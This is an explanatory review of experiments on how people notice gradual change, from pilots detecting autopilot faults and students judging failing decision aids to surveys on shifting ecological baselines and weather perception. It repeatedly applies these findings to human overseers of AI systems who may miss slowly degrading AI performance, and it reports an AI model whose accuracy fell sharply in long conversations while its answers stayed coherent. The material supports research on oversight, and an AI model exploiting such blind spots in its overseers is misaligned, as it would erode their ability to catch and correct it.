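Gai tested this on two graduate students, who watched a bar jitter above and below a line on a screen. About four seconds into each trial, the bar's average position began to move up or down at one of four speeds. The students pressed one of two buttons to report the direction. Each student completed 32 trials at each speed. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of the bar's normal movement.

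| Change per second | Average time to report, first student | Average time to report, second student | Change in level by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08σ | 12.3 s | 13.2 s | 1.0–1.1σ |
| 0.17σ | 9.2 s | 9.9 s | 1.5–1.6σ |
| 0.33σ | 6.8 s | 7.1 s | 2.3–2.4σ |
| 0.5σ | 5.3 s | 5.7 s | 2.7–2.9σ |

The fastest ramp was six times as steep as the slowest. According to the formula, the students should have taken about 2.4 times as long to report the slowest ramp as the fastest, and both took 2.3 times as long. If they had waited for the bar to move a fixed distance from the line, they would have taken six times as long. They reported slower ramps at smaller deviations, as a CUSUM does, so they seem to have combined evidence over time.

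They were also fast. The bar's random movements faded within about a second, so the slowest ramp moved by roughly 0.055σ per independent reading, close to the 0.05σ in the earlier examples. The CUSUM that took 21.6 observations to detect that drift would have needed about 14 seconds here. But it would have given far fewer false alarms than the students, who pressed the button too soon in about 5% of trials in an earlier session with steps.

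These results show that people can detect a slow ramp nearly as well as a good statistical method when they watch one instrument closely and know its normal level. But only two students took part, and they knew that every trial contained a change. Gai also chose the model's settings by trial and error, so the close match to the average times is weaker evidence for the model than the match to the pattern across slopes.

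Another session shows how much a deadline can matter. When trials had no time limit, the students took averages of 17 and 21 seconds to report a step of 0.5σ. When every trial ended after ten seconds, they took less than five. Part of this difference was unavoidable, because a ten-second trial left only about six seconds to respond. To fit the results, Gai also had to assume that people became more willing to risk a false alarm as the end approached. Someone who monitors a process for a year has no such deadline and can't be sure that a fault will appear.

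### Automatic landings and several instruments

Gai then used a Boeing 707 simulator. Two people, one of them a former Air Force pilot, watched the last five minutes of automatic landings and pressed a button when the airspeed or glide slope indicator went wrong. (The glide slope indicator shows whether the aircraft is above or below its descent path.) About 90% of the landings contained a fault.

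In the first set of landings, the faults reached full size almost at once. People took 5 to 25 seconds on average to notice them, depending on the instrument and the size of the fault, and the model matched these times well with the settings from the bar experiment. In the second set, the error built up gradually, with about two thirds of it appearing in the first 20 seconds. Average times for airspeed faults rose to 20 to 62 seconds. The model matched these times too, but only after Gai changed one of its settings, so the landings support the model better for sudden faults than for gradual ones. By the end of the first set, both people had visibly lost enthusiasm for only watching, and Gai began paying them $4 an hour.

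A Dutch programme, reported in *An experimental analysis of human monitoring behavior in multivariable failure detection tasks*, tested a similar model with ramp faults on one or more displays. The experimenters varied how quickly the readings fluctuated, how many displays there were, whether the displays moved together and how large the faults were. Overall, the model agreed well with the results. The size of the deviations when people responded suggested that they kept the same detection strategy when the task changed. People's heart rate and skin resistance changed only with the number of displays and with whether they knew what type of fault to expect.

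Experiments with more realistic flying tasks found much more variable detection times. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on detecting failures, describes a 1968 experiment in which autopilots failed during the final approach. When the failure made the aircraft drift by a quarter of a degree per second, pilots missed 5 of 216 faults and, without a warning light, took about 7 seconds on average to notice them. When the autopilot simply stopped working, they missed 39 of 216 and took about 16 seconds. A fault that is already moving the aircraft may be easier to notice than one that has no effect at first.

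In two later experiments, 29 and 24 pilots flew a simulator in which various parts failed. In the first, they took between 21 and 85 seconds to respond when the nose drifted up or down by 0.2 degrees per second. In the second, an attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, slowly drifted from the correct reading. The fastest pilot responded in 13 seconds and the slowest in 263. Averages like those in the bar experiment can therefore give a poor idea of how long the slowest person might take. When the aircraft suddenly rolled, however, every pilot responded within 5 seconds.

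Faults are also much rarer in real work. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, people watched for one failure during a 30-minute session. More people detected it when it occurred in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

### Watching a machine or controlling it

Many people who used to control machines now watch a computer do it. Researchers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether this makes faults harder to notice. *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977) describes two earlier experiments with opposite results. In Laurence Young's experiment, people who watched took two to five times as long to detect a change as people in control, but in Arye Ephrath's, people who watched were faster and missed fewer faults.

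Wickens and Kessel had five people either track a moving target on a screen with a joystick or watch an autopilot do it. Occasionally, the system's dynamics changed abruptly. A joystick that had set the cursor's speed might now set its acceleration. People in control detected these changes faster but slightly less accurately. In later experiments, according to Gawron, people in control were both faster and more accurate.

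People in control should have an advantage, because they know what they have just told the machine to do and can judge more precisely how it ought to respond. They can also feel their own hand movements change as they adjust to a fault. But someone who fully compensates for the fault removes the error from the screen, leaving only the feel of the controls as evidence. Wickens and Kessel add that a person who waits too long may start to treat the new behaviour as normal, which weakens the evidence, so the baseline can move here too, even though the machine changed in a single step.

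The evidence that feel matters is mixed. In one later experiment, people in control got worse at detecting changes when they had a second tracking task, which also used the hands, whereas people who were only watching got worse when they had to do mental arithmetic. This suggests that people in control were relying on their hands. But in another experiment, a joystick with no resistance, which should have given them less to feel, did not make detection worse.

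In a more demanding experiment in 1977, Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft without outside visibility. The pilots controlled both, one or neither of two axes: lateral (left and right) and longitudinal (up and down). The faults pushed the aircraft off its path without changing how it responded to the controls. Pilots took longer to notice a fault on an axis they were controlling, and every fault they missed was on such an axis.

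Ephrath thought that the extra work of flying explained much of this. But in Wickens and Kessel's experiment, people in control kept their advantage when they had a second task to do, and in a version with three people the advantage grew. If workload were the whole explanation, they should have lost the advantage when they were busier. Detection times in the pilot experiment also did not rise steadily with workload, so Ephrath and Curry concluded that being in control had an effect of its own.

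To reconcile the two results, the engineer William Rouse proposed in 1981 that controlling a machine helps if it provides direct clues to the fault and leaves the person enough spare attention to use them, and otherwise just adds work. This fits both results, because a change in dynamics shows up in how the machine responds to the joystick, whereas the instruments already show that an aircraft is off its path.

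We can learn little about slow ramps from either result, since Wickens and Kessel used only sudden changes and Ephrath's faults developed within a single landing. Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues tested more gradual faults in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (2025). Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated twin-engine aircraft by hand and on autopilot. In one scenario, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. In another, ice built up until the aircraft stalled after about 90 seconds. The researchers told the pilots that the experiment was a test of the simulator's realism, but also asked them to call out anything unusual.

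| Fault | Average time to notice by hand | Average time to notice on autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 20.8 s | 20.4 s |
| Icing | 69.8 s | 77.7 s |

The difference for icing was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058), and there was no real difference for the engine. Rouse's account can explain both. On autopilot, pilots had more time to watch the manifold pressure gauge, and 13 of the 20 first noticed the engine failure there. No gauge showed the icing. The aircraft's nose slowly tended to rise, and on autopilot the main clue was the control column moving forward to compensate.

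With the autopilot on, eight pilots did not notice the icing until the aircraft began to stall, although the control column had by then moved as far forward as it could go. Pilots who had a hand on the column noticed the icing 23 seconds earlier on average than pilots who did not. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so more alert pilots may have been more likely to hold the column.

Two pilots who were flying by hand also missed the icing until the stall. They had been pushing the nose down or adjusting the trim, apparently without realising that they were compensating for anything. The people who sorted tilted ellipses in the earlier experiment also kept up with a drift without having to notice it. An overseer who corrects a few more of an AI system's outputs each month could miss the trend in the same way, because each correction removes a fault without drawing attention to the increase.

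### Displays that show the trend

Most instruments show only the present value, so the person watching has to remember the earlier ones. *Modeling the Effect of Trend Information on Human Failure Detection and Diagnosis* (Owen, 2010) tested whether a display of recent trends would help people monitor the thrusters, fuel tanks and pumps of a simulated lunar lander. Participants had an ordinary flight display in every scenario and the trend display as well in half of them.

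With the trend display, people detected faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately, but their detection was no more accurate and their diagnosis no faster. They may also have raised more false alarms, so part of the gain in speed could have come from people needing less evidence before they reported a fault. That would not explain the better diagnoses, which suggest that the display also gave people useful information.

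A computer can also reduce the trend to a single number. Trigg's tracking variable, which anaesthetists have applied to patients' vital signs, is a running average of recent prediction errors divided by a running average of their absolute values. It stays near 0 while the errors cancel out and approaches 1 or −1 when nearly all of them have the same sign.

Suppose the baseline follows the delta rule with α = 0.1 and both averages use the same rate. On the earlier ramp of 0.05σ per observation, the index would settle at about 0.55, while on a flat record it would usually stay within 0.4 of zero. It would therefore reveal a drift that is hard to see in any single prediction error. But because the index shows only whether the level is moving, it would fall back towards zero once the ramp ended, even if the level stayed 10σ too high. An operator would therefore still need a fixed baseline as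 well.

Another option is to have a computer point out the changes. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, tried this with 22 people, who watched nine readings from a simulated ship that used its thrusters to hold its position. In some scenarios, the readings changed during a long interruption, when people couldn't watch them. An alarm then sounded and they had to work out what was wrong. The aid helped them catch up after an interruption, but it increased their mental workload when they had been watching throughout. Because an alarm sounded for every problem, the experiment did not test whether people would have noticed one on their own. An overseer who looks at a dashboard once a week is nearly always coming back from an interruption, so a list of changes could be more useful to them than to someone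 who watches all day.

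## Experiments on noticing that an automated aid has become less reliable

An automated aid's reliability is the share of its answers that are right. People can estimate that share only by counting or remembering the aid's mistakes, whereas they can check a gauge against a mark on its dial. Experiments that made an aid less reliable without telling participants are the closest laboratory evidence on how well people oversee AI, although most of them used sudden drops rather than gradual ones.

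### Inspecting phone screens with a failing aid

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. Each person worked through 12 scenarios. A scenario began with at least 60 training trials, in which the aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time. Over the next 100 trials, its accuracy either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Any drop apparently happened all at once at the start of those trials, rather than gradually.

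The researchers told participants to watch for a decline in the aid's reliability and press a "Failure" button when they first judged that it had dropped and stayed lower. Participants also checked each of the aid's answers themselves, so they had a chance to spot every mistake.

Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to the reports. If L is the loss in percentage points, the probability that a person has reported a failure by trial 100 is

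P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bL))

For the aid that started at 75%, a was −0.788 and b was 0.312. For the aid that started at 90%, a was −2.359 and b was 0.514. The probability reaches 50% when L = −a/b, a loss that Tan and colleagues call the detection threshold. The threshold is 2.5 points from a 75% start and 4.6 points from a 90% start.

A typical participant was better at telling a 5-point loss from no loss with the good aid (d′ of about 1.5) than with the poor one (about 1.0), even though the poor aid had the lower threshold. Its threshold was low partly because people often reported a failure when nothing had changed. With no loss, the same curves give a 31% chance that a participant reports a failure of the poor aid and a 9% chance for the good one.

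Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record leads people to expect good performance and dismiss early mistakes as chance. This could explain why people made fewer false reports about the good aid. A simpler explanation for their better sensitivity with that aid is that its number of errors varies less by chance. Over 100 trials, the number of errors has a standard deviation of about 3.0 for an aid that is 90% accurate and 4.3 for one that is 75% accurate.

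People also took time to report a loss. With the good aid, the fitted chance that they had reported a 10-point loss was 14% after 20 trials, 54% after 40 and 79% after 60. The chance reached 50% after about 38 trials for a 10-point loss and 91 for a 5-point loss. With the poor aid, it reached 50% after about 41 and 72 trials. At the 50% point, the aid would have made about four more mistakes than usual in all four cases (between 3.6 and 4.6). People who watched the jittering bar in Gai's experiments also seemed to add up small surprises until the total was large enough to report.

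### Comparing people with an error count

Imagine that someone who knows an aid is normally 90% accurate counts its mistakes over 100 trials and reports a failure if there are 15 or more. If the aid's accuracy hasn't changed, it will make 10 mistakes on average, and the person will give a false alarm about 7% of the time. If its accuracy has fallen to 85%, it will make 15 mistakes on average, and the person will report a failure about 54% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, no other rule based on the same 100 right and wrong answers could detect this drop more often without also giving more false alarms.

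For the aid that starts at 75%, a limit of 28 mistakes gives a false-alarm rate close to that of the participants.

| Starting accuracy | Loss | Typical participant reports a failure | Error counter reports a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 9% | 7% |
| 90% | 5 points | 55% | 54% |
| 90% | 10 points | 94% | 92% |
| 75% | none | 31% | 28% |
| 75% | 5 points | 68% | 70% |
| 75% | 10 points | 91% | 94% |

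By these figures, the typical participant did about as well as the data allowed. Participants missed nearly half of the 5-point drops from 90% reliability, but someone who counted all the aid's mistakes correctly would also have missed nearly half.

The match is close enough to be a little suspicious, because the counter uses the aid's exact normal accuracy, while participants had to learn it. Someone who learned it from only 60 training trials and gave false alarms 9% of the time would catch a little under 40% of the 5-point losses. Participants may have done better because they saw the same two starting levels repeatedly over 12 scenarios.

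The aid's mistakes may also have been less random than the calculation assumes. If the experimenters gave each scenario an exact number of mistakes, such as 10 with no loss in reliability and 15 with a 5-point loss, anyone who counted carefully would always be right. The participants' errors would then reflect their own limits rather than random variation in the data.

The fitted rates also describe a typical participant, and participants differed widely in how readily they pressed the button. With the good aid, someone one standard deviation more willing to report would have a 39% chance of reporting a failure with no loss and an 89% chance with a 5-point loss. For someone one standard deviation less willing, the chances would be 1% and 16%. Averaged over all participants, the false-report rate is about 18% and the detection rate about 53%, clearly worse than an error counter could achieve.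 In the model, all these differences come from people's criteria, so it can't show whether some people were also better at telling a failing aid from a sound one.

If the mistakes were random, the main obstacle to noticing a 5-point loss was the short record. Someone counting mistakes would need about 470 checked answers to catch 95% of drops from 90% to 85% accuracy with only 5% false alarms. The reviewer in the Utah example, who samples 100 prescription renewals a month, would need about five months of samples to detect a sudden drop in agreement with physicians from 99% to 97%. Reporting a problem at nine or more disagreements in 500 samples would catch about 96% of such drops, with false alarms about 7% of the time.

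A gradual decline would be harder to catch early. If the aid's reliability fell steadily from 90% to 80% over the 100 trials, it would make 15 mistakes on average, as many as after a sudden 5-point drop. The counter would catch the gradual decline about as often as the sudden drop, but by the end of the trials the aid would be making mistakes twice as often as at the start.

### Judging a robot too soon

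The phone-screen participants seldom pressed the button in the first 20 trials, but people in another experiment judged a robot's reliability after only a few observations. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) had 20 students watch a robot arm in virtual reality as it sorted objects into two coloured bins. The robot put 25%, 50% or 75% of the objects in the correct bin. Participants pressed a button when they felt they understood how reliable it was, and its reliability then stepped up or down by 25 or 50 percentage points or stayed the same.

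Participants knew to look for a change and could see whether each object went into the right bin. They pressed a button when they noticed a change and again when they felt confident about the new level of reliability. They then said whether reliability had gone up, gone down or not changed.

Participants could watch for as long as they liked but typically gave their final judgment after five to seven objects, or 20 to 26 seconds. They were right in 67% of trials with a 50-point change and 48% with a 25-point change. When nothing had changed, they were right only 36% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. The size of the change made no clear difference to how soon they reported noticing a change, which is odd if they were waiting for enough evidence.

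Furuya and colleagues compared these results with what a person could achieve by counting successes. Suppose the robot improves from 50% to 75%, and an observer who sees six objects reports an improvement if at least four go into the right bin. The observer would be right 83% of the time, while participants were right 50% of the time. But this comparison leaves out false alarms. If the robot had stayed at 50%, it would still get four or more successes 34% of the time, and two or fewer just as often. The observer would correctly answer "no change" only after exactly three successes, which would happen in 31% of such trials.

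Counting was therefore hardly better than the participants' judgments when nothing had changed, because five to seven objects are too few. When there was a change, participants did much worse than counting would have done, so they also wasted some of the evidence they had. (The counter knows the robot's original reliability, while participants had only an impression of it.)

Participants chose to answer with so little data. An observer who knows the original level needs to see about 38 objects to tell 50% from 75% with 5% errors of each kind, which would have taken about two and a half minutes. Participants who watched longer were right more often. Each trial ended as soon as they answered, and there were 37 trials in a session of about an hour, so impatience may partly explain why they answered early. But the researchers had asked them to wait until they were confident, which suggests that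 a handful of observations was enough to make them confident.

### Ratings that lag behind

In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) had students classify ships with the help of an automated aid. After each ship, the students saw the right answer and then rated the chance that the aid's next answer would be correct. The researchers did not warn them that the aid's reliability would change or ask them to report any change.

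In one experiment, the aid alternated between 95% and 55% accuracy, switching after every 40 ships. In another, its accuracy began at 90%, dropped to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships, and then returned to 90%. All these changes were sudden. The students' ratings moved in the right direction but lagged behind the aid's true reliability and did not fully catch up. The aid's latest answer strongly affected the ratings. After a period of low reliability, students kept rating the aid lower even once it was working well again.

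The rating slider reset to 50% before every answer, which may have pulled the students' ratings towards the middle and caused some of the gap between those ratings and the truth.

Students accepted the aid's advice more often when they rated the aid above their own ability, but after a period of low reliability, their ratings matched their use of the aid less closely. Someone supervising an AI system might likewise rate it lower without checking its work any more carefully.

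### A fast estimate and a slow one

To find out how people form these ratings, researchers later fitted eight models to the ratings of 240 students in these experiments and an earlier one. In one model, people treat reliability as constant and give every past answer equal weight. In others, they use the delta rule, rely on a few remembered answers, or keep an estimate until the evidence against it becomes strong, as in Gallistel's model. A baseline model included no learning.

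In seven of the eight conditions, the best model ran two delta rules side by side, a slow one with a small learning rate and a fast one with a large learning rate. In this model, a person reports the slow estimate unless the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, in which case they report the fast one. This allows ratings to stay steady in quiet periods but change quickly after a sudden failure. A single delta rule was usually the second or third best model, but it could not match both the strong effect of the latest answer and the gradual changes in people's ratings.

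Suppose, for illustration, that the slow learning rate is 0.05, the fast rate is 0.4, and the fast estimate takes over when the two estimates differ by 10 points. If the aid's reliability dropped suddenly from 90% to 40%, the average gap between the estimates would be about 32 points after three answers. If it instead fell by 0.1 points with every answer, the average gap would never reach 2 points, so the drift alone would not trigger the switch. A single mistake could trigger it by lowering a fast estimate of 90% by 36 points, but that could also happen with an aid that isn't getting worse.

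If the aid's reliability declined steadily, the slow estimate would stay a small, constant distance behind it (about 2 points here), as with any delta rule. A person could therefore rate the aid almost correctly without noticing its decline. This is only an implication of the model, because these experiments did not include a steady decline.

People also differed greatly, which the average result doesn't show. One model was clearly the best for 83% of the students, but it wasn't the same model for all of them. Depending on the condition, one of the delta-rule models was the best for 26% to 61% of these students, Gallistel's model for 9% to 37%, and the model with no learning for 7% to 47%. The model with no learning was the best particularly often when the aid's reliability dropped only from 90% to 70%.

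That drop was small compared with the others, but it tripled the number of mistakes, from 4 in 40 ships to 12. The students saw the right answer every time, so poor data is unlikely to explain the lack of learning. The researchers had already excluded 20 students who seemed not to take the ratings seriously, and some of those who remained may not have either. The comparison also favoured simple models when there was little change to explain.

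### Trust when an aid declines in stages

A series of experiments from Dalhousie University in Canada used a more gradual change. The aid's reliability either fell from 100% to 50% or rose from 50% to 100%, through six levels of 50 trials each. Participants decided whether an image contained more blue or more orange, which was difficult because the split was always 51 to 49. After every ten trials, they rated how far they agreed that they could trust the aid.

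Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues ran the first of these experiments, described in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, in which 98 people used an aid that became either worse or better. The task was supposedly to test soil in different places, so the researchers told participants that the aid's accuracy might vary between locations, but not that it would steadily rise or fall. Participants never saw the right answers.

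Trust in the declining aid started high and fell after a delay. People may have gradually noticed the decline, but because trust also fell among those whose aid was improving from 50% to 100%, some of the fall in both groups may have had nothing to do with reliability. In a second experiment, 49 people used an aid that started at 70% and improved. Their trust rose until the aid reached 100%, then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to rebuild after people have used a very unreliable aid.

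Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, again changed the aid's reliability in steps between 50% and 100%, except that each person answered before seeing the aid's advice and could then change their answer. Among the 80 people analysed, trust stayed flat whether the aid improved or declined. But when people disagreed with the aid, they tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it declined. These two trends clearly differed, although neither was statistically significant on its own.

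People could have behaved this way without noticing any change in the aid. When the aid is always right, the person is wrong in every disagreement. If the aid is right half the time and the person 80% of the time, the person is right in 80% of disagreements. People who feel surer when they are right would therefore stick to their answers more often as the aid declined, just by judging each image on its merits.

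The lack of feedback might explain why trust did not change, since people had only their own uncertain judgments to compare with the aid's advice. To test this, Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave another 80 people the right answer after every trial. Trust still did not change over the six levels. People who had started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout than people who had started with the poor aid.

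Participants had more than enough data to notice the change. The declining aid made no mistakes in its first 50 trials and about 25 in its last 50, and participants could see each one. Their own accuracy fell with the aid's, so they seem to have kept using its advice. Holland and Neyedli suggest that people whose aid is reliable at first may become complacent and stop evaluating it.

However, participants were asked to rate their trust, not whether the aid was making more mistakes, and they might have said that it was. The group averages could also hide some people whose trust fell and others whose trust rose. Comparing these results with those of the phone-screen experiment suggests that people may use good evidence of a decline when their task is to look for one, but make little use of it when they are busy with something else. The tasks differed in too many other ways to be sure that the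 instructions caused the difference in results.

### When people take an aid's word

Even a sudden and very large decline in an aid's reliability can do harm. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports an experiment in which the quality of an AI's advice dropped abruptly after 20 trials. The share of people's moves that were good fell from 70% to 21% over the next five trials, then recovered to 33% over the five after that. The moves they chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, so the bad advice caused the decline. Of the 48 people analyzed individually, only 8% got back to at least 90% of their earlier performance by the end.

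People are even more vulnerable to a faulty aid when they have no answer of their own to compare with the aid's. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with the help of an AI assistant. In the last round, the researchers replaced the assistant, without telling them, with one that gave wrong answers. People mostly accepted these answers, and accuracy fell to about 20% on questions where they had not watched the relevant part of the video. They could have caught the fault by watching it, but had little reason to do so after two rounds of good answers.

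Mistakes were much easier to identify in most of the other experiments. The robot visibly put objects in the wrong bin, and the ship task gave the right answer each time. People who oversee AI systems often have to judge by signs such as whether the answers are coherent and consistent, and those signs can stay much the same while accuracy falls sharply. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, in 100-turn conversations. Its accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last 20, while a measure of the stability of its answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 and a measure of their coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47.

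## Surveys and field data on shifting baselines

Laboratory experiments are too short to show what happens when a level changes over decades and its original observers retire. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that researchers in his field judge fish stocks against those they found at the start of their own careers. Each new generation starts with fewer fish and takes the smaller number as normal, a pattern Pauly called shifting baseline syndrome. According to Jones's 2021 doctoral thesis, *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, Pauly expected it to lead to poor reference points and a gradual acceptance of lost species.

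Baselines can shift even when everyone reads the data correctly. Suppose a stock shrinks by 2% a year and a career lasts 30 years. Each scientist would see a loss of about 45%, but over three successive careers the stock would lose 84%.

### Two kinds of forgetting

In 2009, Sarah Papworth and colleagues distinguished two ways a baseline can shift. In generational amnesia, younger people never learn what older people know about past conditions. In personal amnesia, people who lived through the change come to believe that things were always as they are now. The overseer who took over in September and never saw an error rate of 2% shows generational amnesia. A colleague who was there in January but now remembers the rate as about 5% shows personal amnesia.

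Papworth and colleagues also set out what researchers must show before they claim either. Jones explains that conditions must have changed enough for people to perceive the change, and that researchers must compare people's answers with independent records. The results of that comparison determine which name applies.

| What the records show | What people report | Name |
|---|---|---|
| A change | All describe the present correctly, but younger or less experienced people see less change | Generational amnesia |
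| A change | People of all ages think the past was like the present | Personal amnesia |
| No change | Some people, often older ones, remember a different past | Memory illusion |

Without records, a survey cannot distinguish generational amnesia from memory illusion, because in both cases older people report more change than younger people. Personal amnesia is hard to establish even with records, because people who forgot the change and people who never noticed it would both say that things had always been like this.

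Papworth and colleagues tried this approach in a study of village birds. They found that knowledge of wildlife was disappearing from one generation to the next, according to Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge*. The announcement also warns that time can distort memories of past conditions and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

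### More often cited than tested

Jones says that people cite the syndrome far more often than they test it. She found only three earlier studies of whether it affects conservation managers, and none had compared the managers' perceptions with biological records. Some of the best-known examples are anecdotes. On the Knepp estate in England, where the owners let farmland return to a wilder state, older people reportedly welcomed a landscape like that of their youth, while younger people were more critical. This fits the idea, but preferring a landscape doesn't show that someone is wrong about the past.

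The broadest review, Soga and Gaston's *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2024), is more favourable to the idea that baselines shift. It covered 73 studies from 30 countries, mostly of farmers and fishers. In 55 (86%) of the 64 results that pointed clearly in one direction, older or more experienced people held higher baselines or reported more change. The size of the difference varied greatly. In one study of Italian fishers, the youngest generation named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest, while some studies elsewhere found almost no difference.

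Soga and Gaston counted only the direction of each result, not its size or statistical significance. Most of the studies also lacked detailed records of past conditions. Soga and Gaston doubt that false memories explain much of the pattern, because nearly all the studies took place where the environment was getting worse. They are more concerned about publication bias. Older people had the higher baseline in 22 of 23 results on depleted resources, mainly fish, but in only 24 of 31 on climate. Fisheries researchers often set out to find an age difference, so those who found none may not have published.

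Another problem is that many of the studies asked people how much change they had seen, which depends partly on how long they have been observing. A fisher who started in 1975 has lived through more decline than one who started in 2015, so if both accurately report what they have seen, the older one will report more change. That difference doesn't show that anyone has forgotten or misjudged anything, although the community will still lose knowledge of the earlier decline if older fishers retire without passing it on.

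### Surveys that check the answers

For *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), Jones and three colleagues asked 330 people how common ten British birds were now and had been when the respondent was 18, then compared the answers with long-term bird counts. Older people gave answers that agreed better with the counts and were more likely to see a need to protect three declining species. But according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), understanding the trends was more closely related to the ability to recognise birds by sight than to age, so how attentive people have been may matter more than how long they have lived.

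Jones's thesis also combines answers from Britain and Finland. People who recognised more species or had more years of birdwatching tended to be better at judging which birds were common. Their accuracy about whether each bird was increasing or declining, however, varied only with the species being judged, so knowing a lot about birds does not seem to have helped them recognise trends.

*Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021) found little sign of the syndrome among professionals. Jones and two colleagues asked people connected with British nature reserves how many birds of each of six species were currently on the reserve, how many it could hold at most and how many it should aim for. The answers of more and less experienced people did not differ significantly for any species, and the researchers calculated that any difference a larger sample might reveal would be too small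 to matter much in practice. This is some evidence against Pauly's argument, which was about professionals. Reserve staff may have bird counts to consult, which would give them a baseline that doesn't depend on memory, but the study did not test this explanation.

A survey that finds no age difference may also have missed one if its respondents are of similar age, because they have all lived through much the same change. Jones estimates that such a sample may need up to 45% more people to have the same chance of detecting a difference as a sample with a wider range of ages.

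In *Why do people misperceive long-term environmental change?*, Munteanu, Sousa-Silva and colleagues asked 311 people aged 20 to 80 in Germany's Black Forest how the numbers of eight kinds of tree and ten kinds of bird had changed since they were 18. Only 34% of the answers matched the records, and age made very little difference. The most common error was to report no change when the records showed one.

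These figures probably make people look worse at noticing change than they were. An answer could count as wrong if it gave the right direction of change but the wrong size. The bird records covered the whole state, whereas people may have been thinking of their own gardens. The researchers also had to extrapolate roughly the last ten years of data. One person's sightings may also be too few and too variable to reveal a slow regional trend, so better memory or attention might not have helped.

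People in the Black Forest were more accurate about species that had declined than about those that had increased. This difference may come partly from what people expect, because they also reported declines that had not happened. Anyone inclined to say "declined" will be right more often about declining species, just as the reviewer with the low criterion in the earlier example caught more ramps. The difference in accuracy does not by itself show that people notice decline more easily.

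For *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,018 people about the green space, water and fish in Qunli New Town, a district of the Chinese city of Harbin. Many residents had recently arrived, so age and length of experience in the area did not go together as they usually do. The number of fish species in the river had fallen from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then recovered to 64 by 2020.

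How long people had known the place predicted their knowledge of it, but their age did not. In the fitted model, someone who first knew the area ten years later than an otherwise similar person would answer about 16% fewer questions correctly, and about 21% fewer of the questions about conditions before the new town.

Most people in Harbin judged the trends correctly, in sharp contrast to the Black Forest. But people tended to say that things had improved, which was the right answer for anyone who arrived after the recovery began in 2009. Those who had known the area earlier had seen it get worse and then better. Some of them reported only an improvement, which Gao and colleagues classify as personal amnesia.

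Haluza and Wagner (2025), in *The Drifting Baseline Syndrome*, also found no simple pattern with age when they surveyed 899 German speakers about changes in biodiversity. Younger people were generally less likely to recognise a change, though this did not hold in every age group. People also believed that the diversity of microbes had increased, which hardly any of them could have observed, so at least some answers in such surveys must come from general beliefs rather than experience.

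### How many years of weather set the sense of normal

Surveys ask people to think about the past, which they may seldom do otherwise. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) instead looked at what people chose to say about the weather. The study counted the posts about weather in each county each week, using 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the mainland United States between March 2014 and November 2016.

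The researchers used the average temperature from 1981 to 1990 as a fixed reference for each county and week of the year. Some places and seasons had since warmed or cooled much more than others, so a week equally far from its reference could be familiar in one county and new in another. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users, and estimated how the volume of weather posts depended on the current temperature and on temperatures over the previous 15 years.

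In the colder part of the year, an unusually cold week prompted more posts. There were fewer if similar cold had occurred two to eight years earlier, and after more than five years of such cold, people no longer treated it as remarkable. Moore and colleagues conclude that people base their sense of normal on the weather of two to eight years ago, giving the most weight to the most recent two or three years of that period. Comments on humid heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

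People in counties that had recently warmed commented less on warm weather and more on cold weather. Habituation could explain the drop in comments about warm weather without any change in what people considered normal, but it would not explain the increase in comments about cold. A rise in the temperature they considered normal would explain both changes.

To see whether people had adapted, Moore and colleagues measured how positive or negative the wording was in posts that did not mention weather. Extreme temperatures were still associated with more negative posts after five to ten years, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperatures. The researchers call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the false story that a frog in slowly heated water will stay there until it boils.

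Like the moving baselines described earlier, this one could make even a large change hard to notice. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to projections of the US climate this century under a very high emissions scenario. Measured against that moving baseline, temperatures stayed only slightly above normal on average, and 26% of years seemed cooler than normal.

Twitter posts show what people find worth mentioning, but someone who has stopped posting about mild winters might still remember, if asked, that winters used to be colder. The study is therefore better evidence about when people comment on a change than about what they can notice. The difference may matter little to an overseer, because a change that nobody mentions is unlikely to prompt action.

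### Frozen lakes and temperature lines

A different chart might make gradual change stand out. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu and colleagues showed some people a graph of slowly rising winter temperatures in a fictional town, and showed others only whether the town's lake had frozen each year. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers generated the two sets of data with matching correlations.

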